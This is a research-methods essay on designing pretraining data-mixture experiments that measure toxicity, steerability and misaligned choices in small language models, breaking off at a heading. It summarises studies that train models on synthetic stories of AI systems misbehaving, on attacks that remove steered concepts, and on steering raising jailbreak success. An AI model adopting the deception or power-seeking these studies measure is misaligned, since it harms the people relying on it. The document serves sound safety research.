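| Toxic continuations after | 8% | 27% |
| Fall in percentage points | 12 | 23 |
| Fall as a share of the start | 58% | 46% |

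Both models responded identically in log-odds, but model B looks almost twice as steerable when the change is measured in points, and model A looks more steerable when it is measured proportionally. In the 4chan experiment, the toxic-data model's score likewise fell more under supervised fine-tuning in large part because it started higher.

Ratios can also make a model with a low starting score look better than it is. Castillo and colleagues measured how much of a steered concept survived when an attacker tried to remove it. Some baselines kept over 100%, mainly because steering had barely worked on them, leaving little to remove. The researchers therefore also reported absolute scores, and for one attack they counted only concepts that were clearly present in reasonably fluent text at the start.

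No single number solves this problem, so a study should report the start, the end and the full dose-response curve. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows that results at one dose can mislead. Pinto steered six models in ordinary chat and in a setting with tools, then divided the effect with tools by the effect in chat. In all five cases in the main analysis, this ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For one model, it ranged from 3.9 to 0.6. Comparing two data mixtures at a single steering strength could mislead in the same way.

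Pinto's alternative is to fit an S-shaped curve, which in its standard form is

*y*(*α*) = *y*∞ + (*y*₀ − *y*∞) / (1 + (*α*/*m*)ˢ)

Here *α* is the dose, *y*₀ is the behaviour without steering, *y*∞ is the behaviour at the far end of the curve, *s* is the steepness, and *m* is the midpoint, the dose that produces half the full effect. A lower midpoint means the model responds to less steering. Pinto requires at least five doses that span at least a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the midpoint. By this standard, the three steering strengths in the 4chan study are too few and too close together.

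The fit must exclude doses at which the text has become incoherent. In one of Pinto's cases, the response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, by which point the output was incoherent. The fitted curve put the midpoint past the dose where the text became incoherent and produced the largest positive shift in the study, +20.4. Using the dose at which the response first crossed one half gave a shift of −3.6.

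Doses also need a common unit across models. Typical activation size differed more than 500-fold among the models that Castillo and colleagues attacked, so they expressed each dose as a fraction of that size. Activation sizes will probably be much closer among models that differ only in their data mixture, but this is easy to check.

### Counting the prompts that steering can flip

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, handle the starting point differently. They steer models with 8 billion parameters towards complying with harmful requests and towards refusing harmless ones. A prompt counts as flipped if at least one dose produces the target behaviour in a response that has not degenerated. Their measure leaves out prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour:

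*r* = flipped prompts / prompts not already at the target

Steerability *S* is the unweighted average of *r* over the two directions. If steering flips 153 of 180 eligible harmful prompts and 171 of 190 eligible harmless ones, *S* is (0.85 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.875. Bodin and colleagues also report the share of prompts lost to degeneration and the median lowest dose that flips a prompt. These are useful because *S* alone doesn't distinguish a model that flips at a dose of 1 from one that needs a dose of 12.

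A mixture experiment could adapt this measure to toxicity, but a model with few toxic outputs may have only the hardest prompts left to flip, which would make it look less steerable. Comparing models only on prompts that initially produce toxic outputs from all of them would remove much of this problem.

*S* also depends on the examples used to build the steering vector. On a single model, seven datasets gave values from 0.73 to 0.99. Experimenters should therefore use the same examples to build the vectors for every mixture, preferably drawn from more than one dataset, so that a difference in steering data isn't mistaken for an effect of pretraining.

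### Behaviours that barely respond, and the cost of steering

Some behaviours hardly respond to steering. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on two models and found several where steering pushed almost half the inputs the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that 29% to 43% of samples moved in the wrong direction, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, kept only the three most steerable behaviours for this reason. A pilot on one existing model can show whether a behaviour responds to steering before researchers train a dozen models. The share of inputs that move the wrong way is worth reporting with the average, since a small average effect may hide large effects in both directions.

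Steering reduces fluency. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy loss) and repetition both rose as the researchers steered a larger share of the tokens to reduce toxicity. Steering can also change the length of answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method lengthened them from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. Perspective reads only the first 501 characters, so it would miss most of such an answer. Steering can also make a model less safe. Li and Kasneci found that steering vectors for unrelated behaviours raised the average success rate of attacks on one model from 1.5% to 12.5%.

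A matched comparison by Castillo and colleagues shows most clearly why effect and fluency should be reported together. They built a model with a separate control channel that receives a description of the coming text and cannot be altered by that text. They compared it with an ordinary model of nearly the same size, about 400 million parameters, with the same training data and fine-tuning. A language model judged 100 concepts on scales from 0 to 2. The table shows each method at the strength that gave its highest concept score.

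| Model and method | Concept score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Control channel | 1.51 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary model, activation steering | 1.43 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary model, fine-tuned for each concept | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary model, prompt | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Activation steering nearly matches the control channel on concept score, but the text it produces is unreadable. The control channel uses some of its model's parameters, so an ordinary model can match either the total size or the size of the text-generating part, but not both. Castillo and colleagues trained a second control model, with 286 million parameters, to match the text-generating part, and all its results were within 0.08 of the first control model's. The experiment shows that pretraining choices can greatly alter steerability in models that many researchers can afford to train. However, it changed the architecture and training method,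 not the data mixture.

### Misaligned choices

A forced-choice test presents a situation with an aligned and a misaligned option, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each. It needs no judge and yields a continuous score, the log-odds of the misaligned option. In free generation, the model writes its own answer and a judge rates it. Li and Kasneci prefer free generation because it is closer to realistic behaviour, but it introduces the judge's errors and requires a model that can write a coherent answer. For small models, forced choice is the practical main outcome, and free generation can serve as a check on the largest ones.

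Many models favour an option because of its letter or position. Suppose a model's log-odds for the misaligned option are −0.5 based on content alone, but labelling an option A adds 2 to that option's log-odds. The model then picks the misaligned option when it is labelled A, with log-odds of +1.5, but not when it is labelled B, with log-odds of −2.5. Asking in both orders gives a misalignment rate of 50%, and the rate would stay at 50% if the content log-odds rose to +0.5. Averaging the log-odds over the two orders recovers the −0.5 and would show the change. The share of questions on which the answer flips with the order is also worth reporting.

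Tan and colleagues randomised the positions of the answer options, but models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter varied between datasets. Steering results therefore need to be broken down by position even when the order is balanced.

Prompt wording can also change scores, so the experimenter should fix a set of wordings in advance, give all of them to every model, and compare mixtures within each wording. If two models score 30% and 20% under one wording and 60% and 50% under another, the wording changes both scores by 30 points, but the gap between the models stays at 10 points.

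Tests on models of this size can't show whether the models would carry out a misaligned plan. An agent has to follow instructions, call tools correctly and keep track of its progress, and a misaligned model that fails at any of these can look well behaved. If a model completes each step 80% of the time, it finishes a 20-step plan about 1% of the time, even if it always tries. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, so a gain in competence would look like a rise in misalignment. A forced-choice question avoids this problem but measures only a stated preference, meaning the answer to which the model assigns a higher probability. Behaviour with tools may differ. In Pinto's study, moving the same model from chat to the tool setting lowered the dose needed for half the effect from 33 to 21 in one case and raised it from 4.8 to 5.9 in another.

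### Bits per byte

When small models fail even forced choice, an experimenter can measure how probable they find a reference answer. Bits per byte is

−(1/*B*) × Σ log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer, *p* is the probability of each one, and *B* is the answer's length in bytes. An answer of 12 tokens and 60 bytes with an average loss of 2.0 (in natural logarithms) has 12 × 2.0 / (0.693 × 60) ≈ 0.58 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

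The measure changes smoothly but tracks capability closely, because a better model assigns higher probability to almost any fluent text. Subtracting the value for a harmless answer to the same question partly corrects for this. If the value falls from 0.90 to 0.80 on the harmful answer and from 1.00 to 0.90 on the refusal, the difference stays the same. Style can still skew the difference. Training on forum text makes slang more probable, for example, so the two answers should match in style and length.

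Bits per byte can also move without any change in behaviour. Castillo and colleagues used it in the objective of an attack meant to suppress a steered concept. Running the attack on their larger model for four times as many steps improved the objective slightly, but the judged presence of the concept did not fall. Before bits per byte stands in for a safety outcome, the experimenter should show that:

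1. it ranks mixtures in the same order as the real outcome, among models of one size that can register both;
2. the agreement remains after accounting for loss on ordinary text;
3. it holds on mixtures that played no part in choosing the reference answers;
4. it still holds when the real outcome comes from post-trained models.

A correlation across model sizes is not enough to validate a substitute measure, because capability could drive both the substitute and the original. Castillo and colleagues set a good example with another substitute, a lightweight judge used to train an attacker. They checked it against the main judge on 800 held-out texts, found a rank correlation of 0.875, and still used the main judge for every result they reported.

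### Measuring before and after post-training

Researchers should run the same tests on every model twice, first on the base model and again after identical post-training. The first round measures the mixture's effect, and the second measures how much of that effect survives in an assistant. Both rounds are needed because post-training could mask a large effect, or it could reverse the ranking of the base models, as happened with Tice and colleagues' model trained on examples of misbehaving AI.

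The second round adds little training. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned their 3-billion-parameter model on about 540 million tokens, roughly 0.1% of the 500 billion used in pretraining. The post-training data, their order and the number of steps should be the same for every mixture, and the experimenter should not adjust them to improve a model that scores badly. Test formats should also stay fixed where possible. Continuing plain text and answering in a chat format are different tasks, so the experimenter should run the plain-text version on both the base model and the assistant, and add the chat version for the assistant.

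## What must be held constant when the mixture changes?

One source's share of the training data can't change on its own. If an experimenter raises forum text from 0% to 10%, the model either trains on less of everything else or trains for longer. Both can change its behaviour, so the experimenter has to decide which to accept. A third design, masking, gives every model the same documents but leaves some of the text out of the loss.

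Suppose the baseline model trains on 20 billion tokens of web text. The table shows, in billions of tokens, three ways to train a second model with 10% forum text.

| Design | Web text | Forum text | Tokens read | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Addition | 20 | 2.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Masking | 18 | 2 | 20 | 18 |

### Substitution

Substitution keeps the total amount of text fixed, so adding forum text means removing other text. It shows whether training on forum text is better or worse than training on the same amount of the text it replaces. This is the relevant comparison for a developer who has more web text than the run can use, because another document replaces each one that a filter removes.

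When forum text replaces web text, a change in behaviour could come from the added forum text or from the missing web text. It could also come from the forum text's style rather than its toxicity. Training an extra model can separate some of these causes. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a nearly finished Olmo-1B on the last 4 billion tokens of its original data. They replaced about 5% of this text with 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. For one group of models, they used only the sentences that a classifier rated non-toxic.

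The models trained on non-toxic Reddit sentences recognised toxic comments no better than the original Olmo did, while the models trained on toxic ones improved. Reddit's style alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. The 4chan study has no such control. The Reddit control is imperfect, though, because the non-toxic group was trained on only 97 million tokens from Reddit, less than half as many as the toxic group.

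### Addition

Addition keeps the other text fixed and lets the total rise. An experimenter would use it to test what happens when a developer keeps a kind of text rather than discarding it and training on less. Li and colleagues chose this design for the 4chan experiment, so the model with the most 4chan text trained on 28% more tokens than the clean one. This is a drawback because longer training can itself improve a model.

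Statisticians call an experiment that varies both the blend and the total amount a mixture-amount experiment. A crop's yield, for example, depends on both the blend of fertiliser and how much the farmer spreads. In the 4chan experiment, training one more model on 25.7 billion tokens of clean text alone would have separated the effects of blend and amount. Comparing it with the 20.1-billion-token clean model would give the effect of longer training, and comparing it with the most toxic model would give the effect of replacing clean text with 4chan text at the same training length. These two effects add up to the difference between the clean model and the most toxic model that Li and colleagues trained.

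The share also needs a clear definition, because "25% toxic text" can mean a quarter of the total or a quarter of the clean amount. With 20.1 billion clean tokens, the first definition gives a total of 20.1 / 0.75 = 26.8 billion tokens, and the second gives 20.1 × 1.25 = 25.1 billion. The reported maximum of 25.7 billion matches neither, since it implies 5.6 billion toxic tokens, which is 22% of the total and 28% of the clean amount.

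The ambiguity matters little at 10%, where the two definitions give 2.2 and 2.0 billion toxic tokens. At 25% they give 6.7 and 5.0 billion, a difference large enough to shift the right-hand end of a fitted curve. Reporting the number of tokens from each domain would remove the ambiguity.

### Masking

Every token in a training text has two roles. It is a target that the model learns to predict, and it is context that the model reads when predicting later tokens. Masking removes the first role and keeps the second, as *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) explains. The loss for a document becomes

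−Σ (1 − *m*ᵢ) ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens)

where *m*ᵢ is 1 for a masked token and 0 for any other. Comparing a masked model with an unmasked one trained on the same documents shows whether an effect comes from learning to write a kind of text or from reading it.

Wang and colleagues made this comparison with the Reddit text. They masked the sentences that the classifier rated toxic or possibly toxic, about 115 million tokens. The models trained with masking recognised toxicity better than the models trained normally on the same documents, and wrote significantly less toxic text. This suggests that much of a model's ability to recognise toxic text comes from reading it, and that the tendency to write it comes from learning to predict it.

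Masked text stays in the model's context, so the model may still form useful internal representations of it, as Rathi and Radford point out. In their medical experiment, they therefore also tried replacing the unwanted tokens with a placeholder, which hides the content completely but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

Small masking decisions can greatly affect a model's behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares two models trained with the same data, tokeniser and hyperparameters. During midtraining, one had to predict a special marker token whenever it appeared, while the other only read it. Both behaved equally well before further fine-tuning on risky advice. Afterwards, the model that had only read the marker was markedly safer, and the researchers don't know why.

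Experimenters who mask text should also state how they average the loss. If masking removes a quarter of the tokens in a batch, averaging over the remaining tokens gives each one a third more weight than averaging over the whole batch does.

### Four models and stories about AI

Tice and colleagues used substitution and addition in the same experiment. Their four main models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, differ as follows:

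- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed documents about AI, and other documents took their place.
- The misalignment model had the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave.
- The alignment model had the unfiltered text plus the same amount of documents in which AI systems face similar choices and behave well.

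Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents covering the situations in 2,671 of the test questions, which came from articles and similar sources. They wrote none for another 1,503 questions, which were based on textbook chapters, so these serve as a held-out test. The table gives misalignment rates, measured without a system prompt for the post-trained models.

| Model | Base, main questions | Base, held-out | Post-trained, main questions | Post-trained, held-out |
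|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misalignment documents | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Alignment documents | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The fall on the held-out questions shows that the alignment model did more than memorise answers to the test. The misalignment documents had no effect on those questions in the base model. The alignment model got slightly worse in post-training, and Tice and colleagues suspect this was because the safety data used there dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity, not with deception or power-seeking by the AI.

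The best-controlled comparison in the table is between the last two rows. Those models were trained on the same amount of synthetic text, about the same situations and in the same range of formats, from research papers to film plots. The main difference is what the AI in the story decides to do. The base models' rates of 51% and 9% are therefore good evidence that this difference matters, though the evidence is limited because each model was trained only once.

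Comparisons with the unfiltered model are harder to interpret because no model was trained on synthetic documents that showed AI behaving neither well nor badly. Suppose that training on documents about AI systems weighing high-stakes choices lowers the misalignment rate by 15 points whatever the AI decides, and that bad decisions then raise the rate by 21 points while good ones lower it by 21. The predicted rates are 45 − 15 + 21 = 51% and 45 − 15 − 21 = 9%, which match the observed rates. It's equally possible that there is no such general effect and that good examples have a larger effect than bad ones. Training a fifth model on documents that lay out the same choices without resolving them could distinguish these explanations.

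The content of text about well-behaved AI matters as well as its amount. Tice and colleagues also tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a friendly AI companion. These novels made up 1% to 2% of midtraining but had far less effect than the documents about high-stakes choices. A domain's share of the mixture is therefore hard to interpret without a description of its content.

### What the filter changed besides stories about AI

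The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents. Tice and colleagues replaced them with repeats of randomly chosen remaining documents. This kept the total at 500 billion tokens, but only 453.5 billion were unique, so the filtered model trained on about a tenth of its text an extra time. That much repetition is unlikely to matter much, and the filtered model averaged 48% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

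The breadth of the filter is a bigger concern. Tice and colleagues wanted it to catch all 230 sample documents about hostile machines while removing less than 10% of the data, and they accepted many false positives. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" triggered it most often. The filter therefore removed a good deal of neutral writing about software and science along with the stories about dangerous AI, so the fall from 45% to 31% can't be attributed solely to removing the stories.

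Ignorance of AI doesn't fully explain the result either, because a model that had no idea how an AI would behave should choose at random and score near 50%. A useful control would remove the same amount of neutral technical text and keep the stories, much as the BabyLM study deleted harmless sentences to match the toxic ones it removed.

They also trained a model with both the filter and the alignment documents, which completes a two-by-two comparison of the base models:

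| | No alignment documents | Alignment documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 4.2% |

Tice and colleagues describe the extra benefit of filtering as marginal once the alignment documents are present, since filtering then lowers the rate of misaligned choices by 5 percentage points instead of 14. Measured in odds, however, filtering looks at least as useful with the documents as without them, cutting the odds of a misaligned choice by 57% with them and 45% without them. Testing two changes together as well as separately is worth the extra run because it shows whether the effect of one depends on the other, but the answer can depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or odds.

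### The baseline, the data order and practice questions

Tice and colleagues took the pretrained checkpoint for their unfiltered model from Deep Ignorance, an earlier project on filtering out dangerous knowledge, and midtrained it themselves. They pretrained the new models with the same settings, but the two that got synthetic documents throughout were also trained on their data in a different order. They think this may explain some of the variation in capability. On a test of physical common sense, for example, the alignment model scored 55%, while the unfiltered model and the model with both the filter and the alignment documents each scored 66%.

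The unfiltered model was also the most likely to pick an answer because of its position. This bias pulls the measured rate towards 50%, so it may explain part of the gap between 45% and the other rates.

Other models from the same project started from the unfiltered model's own pretraining checkpoint, with the synthetic documents added only in midtraining. The rate fell to 6% with alignment documents and rose to 67% with misalignment documents, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on where the baseline came from.

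When an experimenter trains every model from scratch, the simplest way to control the order is to swap documents in place, so that the shared documents appear at the same step in every run. It also helps to vary which documents go in. Wang and colleagues trained three models for each condition, each with a new order and a new selection of toxic documents, so their error bars include the variation from both.

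All the models in the alignment study were also trained on multiple-choice questions, which made up 1 billion of the midtraining tokens. Without this shared training, differences in how well each mixture taught the answer format could look like differences in alignment. The results therefore describe base models with some training for the test, and the report of the experiment should state how much.

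### How often the model reads the same text

A small domain with a large share runs out before training ends, and the model reads it again. If domain *j* has *N*ⱼ tokens and receives a share *p*ⱼ of a run of *R* tokens, the number of passes through it is

*r* = *p*ⱼ*R* / *N*ⱼ

Chen and colleagues give the example of a mixture that is 40% code when code makes up only 5% of the available data. If the run is as long as the whole dataset, the model reads the code eight times. To allow at most *k* passes, the share has to satisfy

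*p*ⱼ ≤ *kN*ⱼ / *R*

With a limit of four passes, a forum archive of 0.5 billion tokens can make up at most 4 × 0.5 / 20, or 10%, of a run of 20 billion tokens, and 1% of a run of 200 billion. Chen and colleagues got the best results by applying the limit only to the final mixture and not to the trial mixtures, probably because restricted trials covered less of the range. The limit considerably changed the mixture they chose. As they relaxed it, the share of text about software development kept rising and the share of literature fell.

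The usual rule of thumb, that four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues in which the entire dataset repeated. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, found that when only one scarce domain repeated, the best number of passes through it reached 15 to 20. They ran more than 2,000 experiments with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. They think the steady supply of fresh text from the other domain prevents overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text of the same kind.

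Their formula for the value of repeated text is

effective tokens = *N*ⱼ × (1 + *r*₁(1 − *e*^(−(*r* − 1)/*r*₁)))

where *r*₁ sets how fast the value of another pass declines. If *r*₁ were 10, five passes would be worth 4.3 passes of fresh text, 20 passes would be worth 9.5, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that fewer passes were best. They used substitution, replacing web text with text from the repeated domain in a run of fixed length. Loss on new mathematical text was lowest after about five passes, and the best number of passes was smaller for Wikipedia, code and medical text. The two studies' results may differ because the repeated text took up different shares of the run. Five passes through the mathematical text filled between 12.5% and 50% of the run, depending on the size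 of the collection. In Sedova and colleagues' runs with 50 million German tokens, the best share was between 1.9% and 9.5%.

The studies also seem to disagree about model size because they held different things constant. Sedova and colleagues found that larger models overfit sooner, while Li, Gu and colleagues found that larger models can use slightly more passes. The best number of passes falls with model size when every model trains on the same number of tokens, but it rises when the number of tokens grows in proportion to the parameters, as it usually does in practice.

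Repetition can also make a short trial a poor guide to a long run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles and looked for the share of Wikipedia text that gave a 1.17-billion-parameter model the lowest loss on the articles. In the full run of 3.7 billion tokens, the best share was 15%, which meant training on the articles about five times. At that share, a trial with a sixteenth of the tokens would cover only 30% of the article tokens. Repetition was no longer a problem in the trial, so the best mixture there had no web text.

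Their remedy is to shrink every source by the same factor as the run. If the trial is a sixteenth as long, it uses a sixteenth of the Wikipedia articles, and the number of passes stays at

(*p*ⱼ*R* / 16) / (*N*ⱼ / 16) = *p*ⱼ*R* / *N*ⱼ

With this correction, the trial's best mixture came within 10 percentage points of the right one. The method did worse than ordinary extrapolation for a 30-million-parameter model, which needed about 24 passes in the full run and had too little unique text to learn from in the trial.

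These studies all measured loss, so they don't show how many passes it takes to change toxicity or misalignment. Safety experiments should therefore keep the number of passes the same for every mixture where possible. In a run of 20 billion tokens with a toxic archive of 1 billion, a 25% share requires five passes. A 5% share could then use a fifth of the archive, also read five times. With passes and run length fixed, the amount of unique toxic text has to change with the share, because the share is the unique text times the passes, divided by the length of the run. Training one extra model with the same share but fewer passes through more unique text would show whether repetition affects the property being studied.

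The alignment study largely avoided this problem because Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion synthetic tokens, roughly enough to train each of the two models once on its own set of 5.5 billion.

### When the text appears

Two models trained on identical amounts of the same text can still differ because one was trained on it earlier. Sam, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. The models were trained on only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of training. The data then changed to include rewritten harmful documents, examples of refusals and, in one version, harmful text with an "unsafe" tag. A fourth model was trained on safe text throughout.

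The experiment generated text in two ways. The first was ordinary sampling, and the second kept ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discarded those most likely to lead to the "unsafe" tag. The second method tests how well the tag can steer the model. The table shows which starting points gave the safest results.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Steering with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
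| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on maths | about 20% | 0% |
| Under attacks optimised for each model | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Introducing the new data later mostly made the models more robust in ordinary use, while introducing it early mostly made them easier to steer. The early start also helped a probe tell safe text from harmful text, which fits the idea that the model needs time to learn a reliable meaning for the tag. The last row doesn't fit this pattern, since steered models resisted optimised attacks best when the new data came later.

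Starting earlier also means training on more of the new data. The altered mixture covered 600 billion tokens for the earliest start, 480 billion for the start at 20% and 240 billion for the start at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that amount can't fully explain the results because safety didn't rise steadily with it. The 4chan results weaken that argument. With timing fixed, the benefit of toxic text peaked at a share of about 10%, so the effect of amount can also rise and then fall.

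An experimenter could instead fix the amount of safety data. For example, 24 billion tokens would make up 4% of the whole run, 5% of the last four fifths, or 10% of the last two fifths. The models would then train on the same amount of safety data at different concentrations.

Tice and colleagues tested adding synthetic data much later in training. Some models were trained on 500 million synthetic tokens only during midtraining, the last 9% of the run. Others were trained on the same 500 million tokens after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of midtraining text. The researchers call this extra stage the final 1% of training, although 1 billion tokens out of 551 billion is closer to 0.2%. Each cell gives the base model's misalignment rate, then the rate after post-training, without a system prompt. The unfiltered model's rates were 45% and 35%.

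| When the documents appear | Alignment documents | Misalignment documents |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9%, then 13% | 51%, then 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6%, then 24% | 67%, then 45% |
| After midtraining | 1%, then 15% | 74%, then 46% |

In the base models, adding documents later had a larger effect, even with less than a tenth as much synthetic text. In the post-trained models, adding the alignment documents at the very end gave about nine tenths of the improvement from adding them throughout, while adding them in midtraining gave about half. Misalignment documents made the post-trained model less misaligned than the unfiltered one when they appeared throughout, but more misaligned when they appeared late.

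These rows differ in more than timing. Synthetic text made up about 1% of the data in the first two rows and half of it in the last. The models in the last row also trained for an extra billion tokens, and the learning rate went back up for this stage after falling to zero by the end of midtraining. A fair control would give the unfiltered model the same extra stage with only ordinary text.

Both studies suggest that safety data needn't be present from the start to change how a model behaves in ordinary use, and adding it late takes much less compute. But Sam and colleagues' steering method needed an early start on most tests, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that late insertion did not shift a model's values. A late-insertion experiment therefore can't replace one that adds the data throughout unless someone has checked that their results agree for the property being measured.

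### What to match and what to report

Few experiments can hold everything in this table constant. When an item has to differ, an extra run that changes only that item shows how much it affects the results.

| | Match across models | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Total tokens, or the tokens from every other domain | Tokens from each domain, and what the share is a share of |
| Repetition | Passes through each domain | Unique tokens and number of passes |
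| Masking | Which tokens count towards the loss | Number of masked tokens and how the loss is averaged |
| Content | Style, format and subject of the added text | What a filter removed by mistake, and what replaced it |
| Starting point | Checkpoint, code and hyperparameters | Any model that comes from another project |
| Order | Position of the documents that all models share | Seeds, reshuffling and how documents were drawn |
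| Timing | When the added text starts and stops, and how concentrated it is | Learning-rate schedule and any extra training stage |
| Test practice | Amount and format of practice questions | The stage at which the models saw them |
| Post-training | Data, order and number of steps | Results before and after |

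## Which mixtures should be trained?

A dozen runs can test at most a dozen mixtures, and the choice of mixtures determines which effects the results can separate. Statisticians developed standard designs for choosing which mixtures to test in physical blends such as plastics and fuels. Most of these designs cover the whole simplex, the set of all possible mixtures, but a safety experiment usually needs points in a small part of it.

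### Designs for the whole simplex

Henry Scheffé introduced the simplex-lattice design in 1958. Each domain's share can be 0, 1/*m*, 2/*m* and so on up to 1, and the design includes every combination that sums to one. For *q* domains and a lattice of degree *m*, NIST's *Simplex-lattice designs* gives the number of mixtures as

(*q* + *m* − 1)! / (*m*! (*q* − 1)!)

| Domains | Degree | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|
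| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 24 | 2 | 300 |
| 24 | 3 | 2,600 |

A degree-2 simplex lattice over three domains consists of six mixtures, the three single-domain ones and the three 50:50 splits. A polynomial of the same degree has as many coefficients as the lattice has mixtures, so no mixtures are left over to test whether the polynomial has the right form.

Scheffé's 1963 simplex-centroid design has one mixture for every possible group of domains, with the text split equally among the domains in the group. For *q* domains, this gives 2^*q* − 1 mixtures, which is 7 for three domains but nearly 17 million for 24.

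Both designs put most of their points on the boundary, where at least one domain is absent. NIST advises adding interior points when the aim is to predict outcomes for mixtures that contain every domain. Axial designs, which John Cornell's textbook on mixtures covers, place these points on the lines from the equal split to each corner. For example, the point halfway to the web corner is 2/3 web, 1/6 code and 1/6 forum text.

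### Why single-domain models are poor test points

NIST illustrates the lattice with yarn spun from three plastics. The developers were interested only in pure plastics and two-way blends, so they made 15 measurements on the six mixtures of the degree-2 lattice. The design suited them because pure polypropylene yarn is a real product.

Nobody would release a language model trained only on forum posts or only on code. A code-only model may be unable to continue an ordinary English sentence, in which case its low toxicity score would reflect that inability rather than good behaviour. Small domains also have too little text for a full training run without heavy repetition.

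Such points can also make predictions for realistic mixtures inaccurate. Suppose the toxicity score is 20 with no toxic text, 40 with 10%, and 60 with 100%. A straight line through the two extremes predicts a score of 24 at 10%, which is 16 points too low. The experimenter would have used two runs and learned almost nothing about realistic mixtures.

### Designs for a restricted region

The mixture weight of the domain that matters for safety usually falls in a narrow range near zero, because abusive posts or stories about treacherous AI make up a small part of ordinary web text.

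Suppose the limits are 0–10% for toxic text and 10–30% for code, with web text as the remainder. This region covers only 4% of the full triangle, and neither the 6-point nor the 10-point lattice has a single point in it. An extreme-vertices design finds the region's own corners:

1. Set all domains but one to their lower or upper limits, in every combination.
2. Give the rest of the mixture to the remaining domain.
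3. Keep the mixture if that domain is within its own limits.
4. Repeat with each domain in turn as the remaining one, and drop duplicates.

The example has four corners. The table adds the centre and some other useful points, with shares in per cent.

| Points | Toxic / code / web |
|---|---|
| Corners | 0/10/90, 0/30/70, 10/10/80, 10/30/60 |
| Centre | 5/20/75 |
| Midpoints of the edges | 0/20/80, 10/20/70, 5/10/85, 5/30/65 |
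| Low doses at 20% code | 0.1/20/79.9, 0.3/20/79.7, 1/20/79, 3/20/77 |

The four corners show whether the effect of toxic text depends on the amount of code. If toxic text raises the score by 4 points when code is at 10% and by 12 points when code is at 30%, the two domains interact. In both comparisons, toxic text replaces web text. Comparing 0/30/70 with 10/20/70 shows the effect of replacing code with toxic text, because the web share stays at 70%.

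Additional limits can make the region less regular. If web text must make up at least 65%, two new corners, 10/25/65 and 5/30/65, replace the corner 10/30/60. Software can calculate these corners. *Mixture Experiments in R Using mixexp* (Lawson and Willden, 2016) describes a package that builds designs from the corners of a restricted region and the centres of its edges and faces.

The number of corners grows quickly with the number of domains. With 24 domains, where 23 have two limits each and the last absorbs the remainder, there can be more than 8 million corners. The experimenter then has to merge domains or select a subset of the corners.

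### Spacing the doses of a rare domain

Equal steps between mixtures are a poor choice when small amounts of text may matter. The 4chan experiment went from 0% straight to 5%, so it can't show whether the first 1% caused most of the effect. In the alignment study by Tice and colleagues, synthetic documents had a large effect at a share of about 1%.

Geometric spacing multiplies the share by a roughly constant factor at each step, as in 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, with a separate run at zero. In a run of 20 billion tokens, these shares are 20 million, 60 million, 200 million, 600 million and 2 billion tokens. The next table compares six equally spaced shares with six geometrically spaced ones. The scores come from an invented curve, 20 + 30*p*/(*p* + 0.5), where *p* is the toxic share in per cent.

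| Equal steps: share | Score | Geometric steps: share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 0% | 20.0 |
| 2% | 44.0 | 0.1% | 25.0 |
| 4% | 46.7 | 0.3% | 31.3 |
| 6% | 47.7 | 1% | 40.0 |
| 8% | 48.2 | 3% | 45.7 |
| 10% | 48.6 | 10% | 48.6 |

The geometric steps show the shape of the rise, whereas with equal steps, 84% of the total rise happens between the first two models and the results for the remaining four are nearly flat.

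Geometric spacing leaves a wide gap between 3% and 10%, so an experimenter who expects a turning point there, as in the 4chan study, should add a model at 5% or 6% and extend the range to 20%. A straight line fitted to the geometric shares would also depend heavily on the model at 10%, so the 10% mixture is a good candidate for a repeat run.

### Optimal designs

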